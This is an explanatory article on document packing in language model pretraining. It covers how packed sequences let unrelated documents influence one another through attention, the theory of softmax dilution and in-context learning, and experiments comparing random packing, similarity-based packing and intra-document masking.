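# Document packing and cross-document attention: how unrelated text in the training context affects language models and measurements of them

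## How packing works and what context contamination means

Language models are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train them on very large collections of documents, such as web pages, code files, books and conversations. Training hardware runs most efficiently on sequences of one fixed length, but documents vary in length, so developers usually join several documents end to end to fill each sequence. This is called document packing. A pipeline that draws documents at random may put a court ruling, a bread recipe and a Python file in the same sequence.

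Unless the developer blocks it, the computation for the Python file then includes the recipe and the ruling as well. Context contamination means this influence of unrelated documents on a text's predictions, or on the model's internal activations. It differs from the better-known contamination in which test questions leak into training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes packing in one appendix and, in the next, a search of the training data for 13-word sequences that also occur in benchmarks. The word "contamination" was in use for the effect of packing by 2021, when Krell, Perez and colleagues tried to prevent it in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*.

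### From documents to fixed-length sequences

A tokenizer first turns each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. Windows have since grown much larger, but according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), over 95% of pretraining tokens are still in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer.

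The simplest way to handle a document shorter than the window is to give it its own row and fill the rest with meaningless padding tokens. The hardware does about as much work on a padding token as on a token of text. Krell and colleagues examined the Wikipedia data for BERT, a language model from 2018. At a sequence length of 512, half the tokens were padding (4.17 billion of 8.33 billion), even though BERT's preprocessing had already tried to fill each sequence with sentences. Only 23.5% of the sequences used all 512 positions. In CoLA, a benchmark dataset, 89% of the tokens were padding at a sequence length of 128.

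Packing removes nearly all of this waste. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes the usual recipe in its plainest form. The pipeline appends an end-of-document token to every document, strings all the documents into one long stream, and cuts the stream every 1,024 tokens, wherever those cuts happen to fall. The training target for each window is the same window shifted along by one token, so that every position has a next token to predict. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, write a packed sequence C as

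C = d₁ [EOS] d₂ [EOS] … SPLIT(dₙ)

where [EOS] is the end-of-document token and SPLIT cuts the last document so that C has exactly the required length.

Packing procedures vary. The one that *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes for DeepMind's Gopher model crops each document to at most about 30,000 bytes, adds a beginning token and an end token, joins ten crops, cuts the result into 2,048-token sequences and discards the short remainder. Crops with uniformly random starting points would almost never include a document's first token, so the procedure shifts the random draw to include openings more often.

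Cutting documents at the window's edge does harm separate from contamination, because the model has to predict the rest of a cut document in the next window without seeing its opening. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) proposes best-fit packing, which cuts only documents longer than the window and wastes no more tokens than plain concatenation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI concatenated documents and cut them into 16K-token sequences during pretraining. In the next stage it used best-fit packing, but discarded oversized documents instead of cutting them. It put each remaining document whole into the sequence with the least room that still fit it, and accepted some padding. A difference in results between two packing methods may therefore come from truncation, contamination or both.

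### What each token may draw on

Most current language models are transformers, in which tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. At each layer the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It scores token i against token j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. The softmax function turns i's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for token i is the average of the values under those weights. For a whole sequence at once,

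Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

The mask matrix M holds 0 where token i may attend to token j and −∞ where it may not. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero.

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens in the sequence. Without it, the network could read the next token instead of predicting it. The intra-document mask also requires the two tokens to belong to the same document. A pipeline can build this mask by recording a document number for each position and blocking attention between positions whose numbers differ, as *Regret Pre-training* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does. On a grid of token pairs, the causal mask permits one large triangle, and the intra-document mask permits a row of small triangles along the diagonal.

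Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the text, and the choice of mask determines which probability that is. With the causal mask it is

P(C) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the product runs over all tokens of the packed sequence, so that x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ includes whatever other documents came first. With the intra-document mask it is

P(C) = ∏ₖ ∏ⱼ P(dₖⱼ | dₖ₁, …, dₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎)

where dₖⱼ is token j of document k. Nothing from another document stands to the right of the bar. The mask adds no parameters to the model, and the same weights can compute either product.

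Suppose a 2,048-token sequence holds four documents of 512 tokens each, including separators. This length is realistic, since *Optimizing Training with FlashAttention varlen* (McCormick, 2026) gives a median of about 400 tokens for documents in FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Counting each token's pair with itself, the causal mask allows 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 = 2,098,176 token pairs. The intra-document mask allows 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 pairs in each document, or 525,312 in all. The other 1,572,864 pairs, 75% of those the causal mask allows, cross a document boundary.

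| Document | Pairs within the document | Pairs with earlier documents | Share that crosses a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 131,328 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 131,328 | 262,144 | 67% |
| Third | 131,328 | 524,288 | 80% |
| Fourth | 131,328 | 786,432 | 86% |
| All four | 525,312 | 1,572,864 | 75% |

Documents later in the sequence are exposed to more unrelated text. The model trains on the first document exactly as it would if that document were alone, while the opening tokens of the fourth follow 1,536 tokens from other documents and very few from their own.

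For n documents of m tokens each, attention permits nm(nm + 1)/2 token pairs, of which n(n − 1)m²/2 cross a document boundary. The share is (n − 1)m/(nm + 1), which is very close to 1 − 1/n for documents of ordinary length. It is about half for two documents and about 90% for ten. Unequal lengths lower the share. For example, one document of 1,536 tokens followed by one of 512 gives 37.5%. These figures count permitted pairs, not attention weight. A trained model can give most tokens from other documents weights near zero, and how far it does so has to be measured.

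The same example also shows why developers put up with the problem. If each of the four documents were padded to fill its own row, they would take up 8,192 positions, and 6,144 of those, again 75%, would be padding. When documents are of equal length, the share of positions that would be padding without packing nearly equals the share of attention pairs that cross document boundaries with it.

### Separators, beginning tokens and position numbers

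Developers choose the separator, the position numbers and the mask independently, and written accounts of training often mention only one of them. An end-of-document token alone does not block attention to earlier documents, but the model can learn from it that the earlier text no longer matters. With an intra-document mask, the separator is unnecessary for this purpose, as Krell and colleagues point out, but a model that generates text still needs some way to mark that it has finished.

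Some models also rely on a beginning-of-sequence token, and a window that opens in the middle of a document lacks one. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) warns that models of Google's Gemma type get substantially worse when it is missing. The project's pipeline therefore splits long documents at the ends of sentences, paragraphs or sections, and packs the pieces so that each fits within one window.

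Position numbers mark each token's place in the sequence. BERT adds a separate vector for each absolute position, so the second document in a pack would get different position numbers than it would alone. Krell and colleagues restart the count for each document, so a document of two tokens followed by one of three gets the positions 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. Many newer models instead use rotary position embeddings, in which position affects the attention score only through the distance between two tokens. McCormick gives the example of a 400-token document that starts at position 21,000 of a long buffer. Under an intra-document mask, its attention patterns are the same as at positions 0 to 399, so a reset changes nothing. Without the mask, a reset would make positions ambiguous, because tokens from the previous document could appear to be at the same position as the current token or after it. Zhao,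 Qu and colleagues applied their mask without a reset, which keeps the position information identical between their masked and unmasked models.

Even with a correct mask, information can leak from one document into the next through the prediction of the first token. The network predicts that token from the position just before it, which holds the previous document's separator, and the separator has attended to the whole of the previous document. An ordinary implementation therefore conditions the first factor of each document on unrelated text, whereas the formula above conditions it on nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists leaving the first token of each new document out of the loss as a remedy, separate from the single separator, the document numbers for the mask and the position reset.

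Training software makes the same separation. A version of the Megatron-LM training code at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has one switch that resets the attention mask after an end-of-document token and another that removes the loss on those tokens. Both are off by default. Huawei's *支持EoD重置* ("Support for end-of-document reset"), a guide to running Megatron on its own chips, describes a third switch for position numbers and confirms that packed documents attend to one another by default.

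### Early choices about masking

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a study of how best to train BERT, made the first notable comparison. It trained one model on 512-token inputs that could cross document boundaries, with a separator between documents, and another on inputs that each came from a single document. The single-document model did slightly better on most tests. Its median scores over five random initializations were 79.7 against 79.1 on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0 and 65.6 against 64.8 on the reading test RACE, and the two models tied at 84.7 on the inference test MNLI. Liu and colleagues still kept the packed format, because single-document inputs made the batch size vary and made comparisons with other work harder. The experiment changed the contents of the inputs but left the attention mask unchanged, so it is only indirect evidence about contamination.

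GPT-3 set the pattern for models that generate text. Its developers always trained on full 2,048-token sequences, packing short documents together without a special mask. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* justifies this on the grounds that it is efficient and that the end-of-text token lets the model infer that the text before it is unrelated. This is plausible, but the passage offers no comparison run to support it.

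Krell and colleagues tested packing on BERT in 2021. Their best algorithm combined up to three sequences in each pack and left 0.3% padding. With a mask to block attention between sequences and a position reset, the packed model trained about twice as fast as the unpacked one and learned as well. When they removed only the mask, loss and accuracy became drastically worse, and longer training did not fix this. When they removed only the position reset, accuracy stalled at 71.8%, just short of the 72.1% target. These results are strong evidence for BERT but transfer poorly to models like GPT-3. BERT attends in both directions, so without the mask every document in a pack was exposed to all the others, not only the earlier ones. The runs also started from a standard checkpoint, presumably one that had not been trained on packed text, so part of the damage may come from the sudden change of format.

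### How masking became cheap

GPT-3's developers avoided real overhead by not masking attention between documents. The obvious way to apply an intra-document mask is to compute every attention score in the sequence and then discard the masked ones, which saves no computation and requires handling a large mask matrix. Fast attention code did not help at first because it came as kernels, low-level programs for the graphics processor, each written for one fixed attention pattern. The team behind PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, listed document masking among the variants that often needed a new custom kernel and otherwise ran slowly.

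With variable-length kernels, the pipeline instead lays all documents end to end in one buffer and passes the kernel a list of the positions where each begins, such as 0, 512, 1,024, 1,536, 2,048 for the example above. The kernel then runs causal attention inside each document and never computes the cross-document scores. For a buffer of 64 documents of 512 tokens, this requires a quarter as many scores as 2,048-token rows, since each row holds four documents. McCormick, who works through this example, reports an eighth as many. The gain in practice is far smaller, because attention is only part of the computation and processors handle a few large multiplications more efficiently than many small ones. Switching nanochat, a small open training project, to this method cut its training time by 1.8%. Zhao, Qu and colleagues instead measured a 4% slowdown, compared with slowdowns of 32% or 52%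 with an explicit mask matrix.

PyTorch has included the method since October 2025 as *torch.nn.attention.varlen*. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* describes a companion tool that lets users write a document mask in a few lines of Python. Overhead is therefore a weak reason to leave the mask off for sequences that fit on one processor, though developers of current models still differ on whether to apply it.

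When a sequence is too long for one processor, developers split it across several. A common scheme passes keys and values around a ring of devices and assumes that every segment attends to all earlier ones. Packed documents break that assumption, so the system must either compute unneeded attention or work out which transfers to skip. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler for this purpose in *HSAP*. Practical shortcuts can also reintroduce a small amount of cross-document attention. For example, the list of document starting points usually has a fixed number of slots. McCormick suggests merging short documents when a batch contains too many of them, and acknowledges that the merged documents then attend to each other.

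## Why unrelated context could matter: the theoretical arguments

In theory, cross-document attention need not do any harm. Suppose a sequence holds document A and then document B, and the pipeline drew the two independently, so that P(A, B) = P(A)P(B). The probability of B's next token, given all of A and the part of B before it, is then

P(bⱼ | A, b₁, …, bⱼ₋₁) = P(A)P(b₁, …, bⱼ) / [P(A)P(b₁, …, bⱼ₋₁)] = P(bⱼ | b₁, …, bⱼ₋₁)

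because P(A) cancels. A perfect predictor would give the same probabilities with A in view as without it, and the causal mask and the intra-document mask would allow the same lowest loss. The argument needs a visible boundary. Without one, the predictor could not tell whether the text still belonged to A, and A would remain informative. This is why the end-of-text token carries so much of the case for leaving out the mask in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

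A trained network is an imperfect predictor. It has to learn from a finite amount of text that whatever precedes a separator is useless, and to learn this using softmax attention, which gives some weight to every token the mask allows.

### Learning to ignore earlier text

In a finite corpus, some words in one document will correlate by chance with words in the unrelated document packed after it. If a bread recipe precedes a Python file with an unusual function name, the training step slightly strengthens the model's reliance on whatever in the recipe helped predict that name. These chance correlations should average out over many random pairings, but they can still add noise to individual training steps.

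The effects of unrelated context do not average out if the same documents are repeatedly packed together. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 2B further on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and then tested its recall. With two articles per sequence and new pairs on every pass through the data, the model answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With the same pairs in the same order on every pass, it answered 57.0% correctly, slightly below the 58.6% it reached without packing. Training on fixed pairs also led it to give the wrong content for 32.9% of the articles it had correctly named, compared with 15.5% without packing. The paired articles came from the set supplied with the same question, and pretraining runs usually repeat documents far less,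 so the result supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect is in pretraining.

More data may not be enough either. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied a task that mostly requires ignoring irrelevant input. Each string is a series of write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and after a read the model must repeat the bit from the latest write. They proved that a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can represent the solution. Transformers trained on strings with about 80% "ignore" instructions appeared perfect on new strings of that kind, but made sporadic errors when the share was 98% or 10%. A small recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, made no errors in any of 100 runs. Penalizing diffuse attention cut the transformers' errors by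 a factor of ten but did not eliminate them. Including the rare kinds of string in training worked best.

So a transformer that can ignore irrelevant text in principle may still not learn to do it reliably. However, the comparison with packing is loose. Packed pretraining gives a model a huge number of examples in which the text before a separator is irrelevant to the text after it, and the flip-flop models did well on patterns that were common in their training. By analogy, models trained on packed documents should have trouble mainly with unusual arrangements, such as a very short document after a very long one.

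### How softmax dilutes attention

Consider a token that can attend to 256 tokens of an unrelated document, each with a score of 0, and 32 relevant tokens of its own document, each with a score of 2. Softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total. A relevant token counts for e² ≈ 7.39 and an unrelated one for e⁰ = 1, so the unrelated tokens together take

256 / (256 + 32e²) = 256 / 492.4 ≈ 52%

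of the attention. Each relevant token outweighs each unrelated one by more than seven to one, but there are eight times as many unrelated tokens. With U unrelated tokens, R relevant ones and a score gap of g, the share is U / (U + Re^g). The table keeps R at 32. Its middle column matches the position of a token early in the fourth document of the earlier packing example, and its last column roughly fills an 8,192-token window.

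| Score gap | 256 unrelated tokens | 1,536 unrelated tokens | 8,000 unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 52% | 87% | 97% |
| 4 | 13% | 47% | 82% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 11% | 38% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 7.7% |

The unrelated share depends heavily on the gap, which the network learns. Keeping that share at 1% requires a gap of 6.7 with 256 unrelated tokens and 8.5 with 1,536. Each doubling of the unrelated text raises the required gap by only ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

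In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the scores of n tokens span a range δ, every token's weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n (at the usual softmax temperature of 1). No weight is therefore exactly zero, and with a fixed range every weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. They also measured δ in two Gemma models reading a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2B model, it averaged 5.69 across the attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel). At that range, the unrelated share in the example could not fall below 2.6% with 256 unrelated tokens or 14% with 1,536, even if every relevant token had the top score and every unrelated token the bottom one. But the heads differed widely, and the largest range in the 2B model, 14.78, would allow a share of about three millionths with 256 unrelated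 tokens.

The theorem concerns inputs that keep growing while the range of scores stays fixed, so it does not show that packing must do damage. In the accompanying experiment, which fits that description, a small attention model trained to find the largest of up to 16 items focused sharply on the right one, but lost focus as the sets grew beyond 16. Packed pretraining uses sequences of a fixed length, so the network can adapt its scores to that length.

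Models can fail to find the right document in very large collections, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes these failures to dilution. One remedy it tests multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to log N, where N measures the size of the collection. This matches the growth needed in the example. Another keeps only a shortlist of documents in the softmax. A different approach replaces softmax with *entmax*, a family of functions that can return zeros. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the conditions under which entmax gives all the weight to k top-scoring tokens. For one member of the family (α = 2), a gap of 1/k suffices. In the example that is 1/32, so a gap of 2 would give the unrelated document zero weight. The intra-document mask also gives it zero weight, but the network doesn't have to learn a gap.

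### Attention weight is not influence

The unrelated document's 52% share of the attention weight may overstate or understate its effect on the result. Attention adds up value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is tiny. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Suppose the unrelated tokens in the example all have the same value vector of length 0.1, and the relevant tokens share one of length 1. The unrelated document then contributes a vector of length 0.052 and the relevant text one of length 0.48, about nine times as long. A token with a small weight can also contribute a lot if its value vector is very long.

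Liu, Ash and colleagues found cases in their flip-flop models where the wrong token received the most attention but the output was still correct. In these cases, the correct token had the longest weighted value vector. They also point out that the network can map all "ignore" tokens to directions that the value matrix removes, so dilution leaves the output almost unchanged once a later step restores its scale. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares raw attention with three measures that take value vectors into account, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its main test excludes attention sinks (tokens that draw heavy attention whatever their content) because deleting them distorts the comparison.

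Zeroing the value vectors of irrelevant tokens is less useful for packed documents than for flip-flop strings. An "ignore" token is irrelevant to every later token, so its value vector can safely be zero. A word in the bread recipe is relevant to the rest of the recipe but not to the Python file after it, and within a given head its value vector is the same for both. Only the attention score depends on which token is attending. The network must therefore separate the documents mostly through the scores, or let the recipe's contribution through and cancel it later.

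### Related documents reverse the argument

P(A) cancelled only because A and B were independent. If they are related, A can carry information about B's next token that B's own earlier text lacks. A perfect predictor's average loss then falls by exactly the conditional mutual information, which is never negative. Suppose B is a short biography that reaches the words "was born in", and A is a longer article about the same person. If A raises the probability of the right town from 10% to 80%, the loss on that token drops from 2.30 to 0.22. An intra-document mask would prevent this drop by blocking attention from B to A.

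Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason to place related texts in the same sequence. If two sentences appear in separate training examples, the first can affect how the model processes the second only through a change to the weights, and the learning rate η makes that change very small. Levine and colleagues measured how strongly a network can tie two sentences together by its separation rank. This is the smallest number of terms needed to write the output as a sum in which each term is a function of the first sentence times a function of the second. At rank 1, the output cannot reflect how the sentences fit together. For a network of L layers and width d, the logarithm of the rank can reach the order of

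- L · d when the sentences share a training example
- at most (L − ½ log₃(1/η)) · d when they do not

up to smaller factors. With learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, separating the sentences costs the equivalent of roughly four to six layers. The proof covers a simplified network without softmax, and it concerns what a network can express, not what training will find.

In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a RoBERTa model further on sentence-similarity data and Wikipedia sentences, changing only how the data was arranged. The average score was 61.0 when each example shared its input with similar Wikipedia sentences, 60.0 when it shared its input with random sentences from the same pool, and 58.8 when the similar sentences were in the same batch but in separate inputs. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) later applied the idea to whole documents by reordering the corpus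 so that related documents land in the same window.

A model's extra power to connect texts in one sequence makes real links between related documents easier to learn. It presumably does the same for accidental links between unrelated documents, because it doesn't depend on whether the connection is real.

### In-context learning as inference about a document

Users of language models often put several unconnected examples in a prompt and expect the model to work out the task from them, with no change to its weights. This is in-context learning, and it looks rather like packing, since the prompt also strings independent pieces of text together. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace the ability to the structure of documents. In their account, a hidden *concept* governs each document. The concept behind short biographies,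 for instance, makes a nationality likely to follow a name. To predict well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model combines the predictions that follow from each possible concept, weighting each by how probable the prompt makes that concept. If the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the biography concept becomes probable, so the model should complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

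Such a prompt is an odd text, because real biographies do not jump from one person to the next after four words. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can still succeed. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is about e^(nr), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is −0.5, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The ratio r is negative only if the evidence inside each example exceeds the error that the unnatural joins introduce, so longer examples help.

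The account makes strong assumptions. Each document has one concept throughout, and its text follows a hidden Markov model, a simple process that steps between unseen states and emits a token at each. The delimiter between examples must not be strong evidence for one concept over another. The prompt's concept must appear in the training data, and the model must fit the training distribution exactly, the same idealization as in the independence argument. The theory does not cover training sequences in which the concept changes partway through. In the experiments, each training document was 10,240 tokens long and the model's window was 1,024, so a single document could fill ten windows. In-context learning appeared under these conditions but failed when the training data had only one concept or consisted of random transitions between tokens.

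With packing, a sequence no longer corresponds to a single concept. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) restates the theory as two steps, inferring the hidden variable from the context and then using it to predict. Unrelated text interferes with the first step. At a document boundary, an ideal reader would return to its starting beliefs about the concept. Suppose a model does this imperfectly and assigns a 10% probability to the old concept still applying. Its probability for the whole new document is then at least 90% of the ideal one, so its total extra loss is at most −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, however long the document is. That is tiny when averaged over 400 tokens, and most of it would fall near the beginning, before the new text has made its own concept clear. This limit would not hold for a model that often missed boundaries altogether.

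Training on packed text also conflicts with learning from examples in a prompt, because it rewards a model for ignoring earlier text that the model would need to use when learning from examples. A model can do both if different markers separate documents and examples. If end-of-document tokens separated the examples in a prompt, a model's training on randomly packed text would favor ignoring all but the last example.

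### What the arguments predict

Only the result for a perfect predictor is strict. Text from any number of independent documents does not worsen its predictions, as long as it can identify the document boundaries. If an experiment finds that attention to unrelated text hurts performance, the cause must be imperfect learning, a limit of the architecture or unclear boundaries.

The harm from unrelated context should grow with the number of documents per sequence. With more documents, more of the permitted token pairs cross a boundary, and the unrelated share of attention rises if the attention scores stay the same. It is plausible that the loss rises too, but not certain, because training can widen the gap between the scores of relevant and unrelated tokens, and the gap needed grows slowly. In the HotpotQA experiment by Prato and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B misremembered 11.1% of correctly named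 articles after training with two per sequence and 47.4% after training with ten. This fits the prediction, although the articles were related and the larger packs also put more text into each training step.

As documents become more closely related, the harm from sharing a context should shrink and may turn into a benefit. Earlier text can never raise a perfect predictor's average loss, and lowers it whenever the text adds information. Whether a real model learns to use that information, and whether the benefit carries over to documents read alone, are empirical questions. Similarity of topic is also an imperfect guide, since one bread recipe may help little in predicting the next word of another by a different author. Related documents also make rare words recur in clusters, a property called burstiness that may help in-context learning for separate reasons.

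The harm from unrelated context may shrink with scale, but the theory doesn't prove that it will. A larger model trained on more text should come closer to the perfect predictor, which suggests less harm. However, Liu, Ash and colleagues found no steady relation between a transformer's size and its error rate on unusual flip-flop strings, and the average score range that Veličković and colleagues measured was almost the same in Gemma 7B (5.82) as in Gemma 2B. Measuring loss alone might not settle the question, because models with the same loss can differ in how well they use context. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, models with 12 and 16 layers both had a validation loss of 1.33, but their average in-context accuracy was 81% and 85% respectively. Zhao, Qu and colleagues, who compared masks in models of 1.3 billion parameters, acknowledge that larger models might give different results.

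## Pretraining experiments that compare packed and masked training

The fullest comparison comes from Zhao, Qu and colleagues, who trained eight language models on the same documents and changed only how those documents shared a sequence. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and closely followed the design of Meta's LLaMA. Each read 150 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned public collection. Web pages make up 79% of those tokens, and the rest is code from GitHub, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Four models had a window of 2,048 tokens (2K) and four a window of 8,192 (8K). At each window size, the four models differed as follows:

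- Random packing fills each sequence with documents from any source, under the ordinary causal mask.
- Same-source packing takes all the documents in a sequence from one source, so that code never sits next to news.
- BM25 packing puts similar documents together. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The pipeline starts with a random document, adds the one most similar to it, then the one most similar to that, and so on.
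- Masked training uses the intra-document mask.

The paper's document counts imply an average length of about 1,080 tokens. A 2K window therefore held about two documents on average, and an 8K window between seven and eight. If all documents had the same length, about 47% of the attention pairs that the causal mask permits would cross a document boundary at 2K and 87% at 8K.

The table below shows the main results. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other columns, which give percentages. The perplexity and reading averages are calculated from the paper's individual rows because some of its printed averages do not match them.

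| Window | Training | Perplexity, all sources | Perplexity, code | In-context learning | Closed-book questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | Random packing | 9.20 | 5.53 | 63.5 | 10.3 | 30.3 |
| 2K | Same-source packing | 8.83 | 5.52 | 65.0 | 11.1 | 30.9 |
| 2K | BM25 packing | 8.55 | 4.59 | 70.9 | 11.3 | 32.4 |
| 2K | Masked | 8.41 | 4.25 | 70.5 | 11.6 | 32.5 |
| 8K | Random packing | 9.07 | 7.50 | 62.4 | 8.0 | 29.6 |
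| 8K | Same-source packing | 8.85 | 7.01 | 66.0 | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| 8K | BM25 packing | 8.29 | 5.46 | 69.5 | 8.2 | 32.7 |
| 8K | Masked | 8.08 | 5.01 | 71.2 | 11.0 | 33.2 |

The mask beat random packing in every column at both window sizes. The 4% slowdown is small beside these gains.

### Perplexity by source

In the printed averages, the mask lowers perplexity from 9.172 to 8.410 at 2K and from 9.065 to 8.079 at 8K. The 2K rows for random packing actually average 9.198, which makes the gap 0.79. The paper reports a gap of 0.883, which matches neither its rows nor its averages. Subtracting the 8K average for BM25 packing gives exactly 0.883, so the figure is probably a slip. The 8K gap of 0.986 agrees with the rows.

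The gap is wider at 8K, as expected if harm grows with the number of documents per sequence. Two window sizes with one model each are thin evidence for a trend, but the individual sources add some support. Documents from C4, one of the two web collections, average about 520 tokens and Wikipedia articles about 810, so most of them fit in either window, and the longer window only adds more neighboring documents. The masked models had nearly the same perplexity on these sources at both sizes (13.20 and 13.17 on C4, 6.08 and 6.07 on Wikipedia). With random packing, perplexity rose from 13.88 to 14.42 on C4 and from 6.81 to 7.01 on Wikipedia. The results on code and StackExchange are harder to interpret because perplexity there rose with the window in all four conditions, which the paper does not explain.

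At a context length of 8K, the mask lowered perplexity least on scientific papers (4%) and books (6%). Only these two sources have an average document longer than the context window, so their text shares a sequence with other documents least often. Their small gain presumably comes from the mask's effect on the weights, which all sources share.

The mask helped most on code, where it cut perplexity by 23% at 2K and 33% at 8K. Same-source packing barely helped with code at 2K (5.53 to 5.52), so unrelated code in the context is also harmful, not only web text. Code depends heavily on exact names from earlier in the same file, and two random GitHub files may be in different languages and define different names. That may be why BM25 packing, which groups documents that share words, lowered perplexity to 4.59.

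The overall average counts all seven sources equally. Code accounts for 36% of the summed improvement at 8K but supplies only 5.2% of the training tokens. A fairer average weights each source by its share of the training tokens. By that measure, the mask reduces the loss per token by about 0.09, which corresponds to 9% lower perplexity. The 8K model's most probable next token was also correct slightly more often with the mask, 60.3% of the time against 59.0% without it.

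### How close good packing comes to a mask

BM25 packing achieved 82% of the mask's improvement in perplexity at 2K and 79% at 8K, without restricting attention between documents. However, it needs more preparation. The pipeline searched a buffer of 3,072 documents at a time and processed 50,000 tokens a second on 16 processor cores. At that rate, 150 billion tokens take about 35 days, though many machines can share the work.

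A smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that the benefit of packing related documents together depends heavily on how the pipeline finds them. They trained models of 0.3 billion parameters on 13 billion tokens with a 2K window. Perplexity was 15.47 with random packing and 12.44 with the mask. Drawing documents at random from a single-source buffer gave 14.24, and retrieving all of a sequence's documents at once gave 13.50. Retrieving them in a chain gave 12.53 with a buffer of 4,096 documents and 13.66 with a buffer of 2,048. A neural retriever, which compares meanings instead of words, reached only 13.72.

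### In-context learning, recall and reading

To test in-context learning, the researchers gave each model a prompt of labelled examples and asked it to classify a new text. The seven tasks included judging reviews, sorting news by topic and detecting hateful tweets. The 2K models received 20 examples and the 8K models 48. Masked training beat random packing in average accuracy by 7.0 points at 2K and 8.8 at 8K. But on film reviews, the masked 8K model scored 72.4%, below the randomly packed model's 76.0%. Results also varied with the choice of examples, and on film reviews the standard deviation was about 14 points for some models.

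Closed-book questions test what a model remembers, because the prompt contains no passage with the answer. The score is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer exactly. The mask raised the score from 7.99 to 10.99 at 8K, a relative gain of 38%, and from 10.33 to 11.60 at 2K. BM25 packing scored only 8.23 at 8K, so placing similar documents together gave little of the mask's benefit on this test. Random packing also scored lower at 8K than at 2K, even though both models were trained on the same documents. The prompts differed, with 48 example questions at 8K and 12 at 2K, but the masked models' score fell by only 0.6 points with the same change in prompts.

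The reading column averages six tests in which the prompt supplies a passage. At 8K, the mask leads with an average of 33.18. BM25 packing's six scores average 32.71, although the paper prints their average as 34.54. BM25 packing has a clear advantage on one of the six tests, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. It scored 14.5 at 8K, against 12.6 for the mask and 10.5 for random packing. Training on chains of related documents would plausibly teach a model to connect passages.

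In another test, each prompt contained 30 documents, only one of which held the answer. The masked and BM25 models tended to find the answer more often than the other two models when that document was at the beginning or in the middle of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether burstiness, the clustering of rare words, could explain the results. They fitted Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, to the tokens of each training sequence. A lower α means more clustering. At 8K, α was 1.976 for random packing, 1.951 for same-source packing and 1.925 for BM25 packing, and in-context accuracy rose in the same order. The data for masked training had an α of 1.952, almost the same as same-source packing, but the masked model was 5.3 points better at in-context learning and 3.1 points better at closed-book questions. Clustering therefore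 cannot explain the benefit of masking, though it may contribute to the benefit of BM25 packing.

The error ranges in the paper come from changing the examples in the prompt, not from repeating the training, so they omit variation between training runs. This matters little for the large and consistent gaps in perplexity, but a difference such as 70.9 against 70.5 in the table doesn't show which method is better.

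### The objection about single-document scoring

The perplexity results may be biased in favor of the masked models. Zhao and colleagues scored each held-out document with no other text before it. The masked models had trained under this condition, while the packed models usually had other documents in their context. Some of the gap could come from testing the packed models in an unfamiliar format instead of from poorer learning.

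The packed models had some training on this format, because the text at the start of every sequence has nothing before it. About half of the documents were in that position at 2K, and one in seven or eight at 8K. Even the 8K models were trained on about 18 million such openings, which should be enough to learn the format. But they had fewer of them than the 2K models, so we would also expect a wider gap at 8K if the objection were correct.

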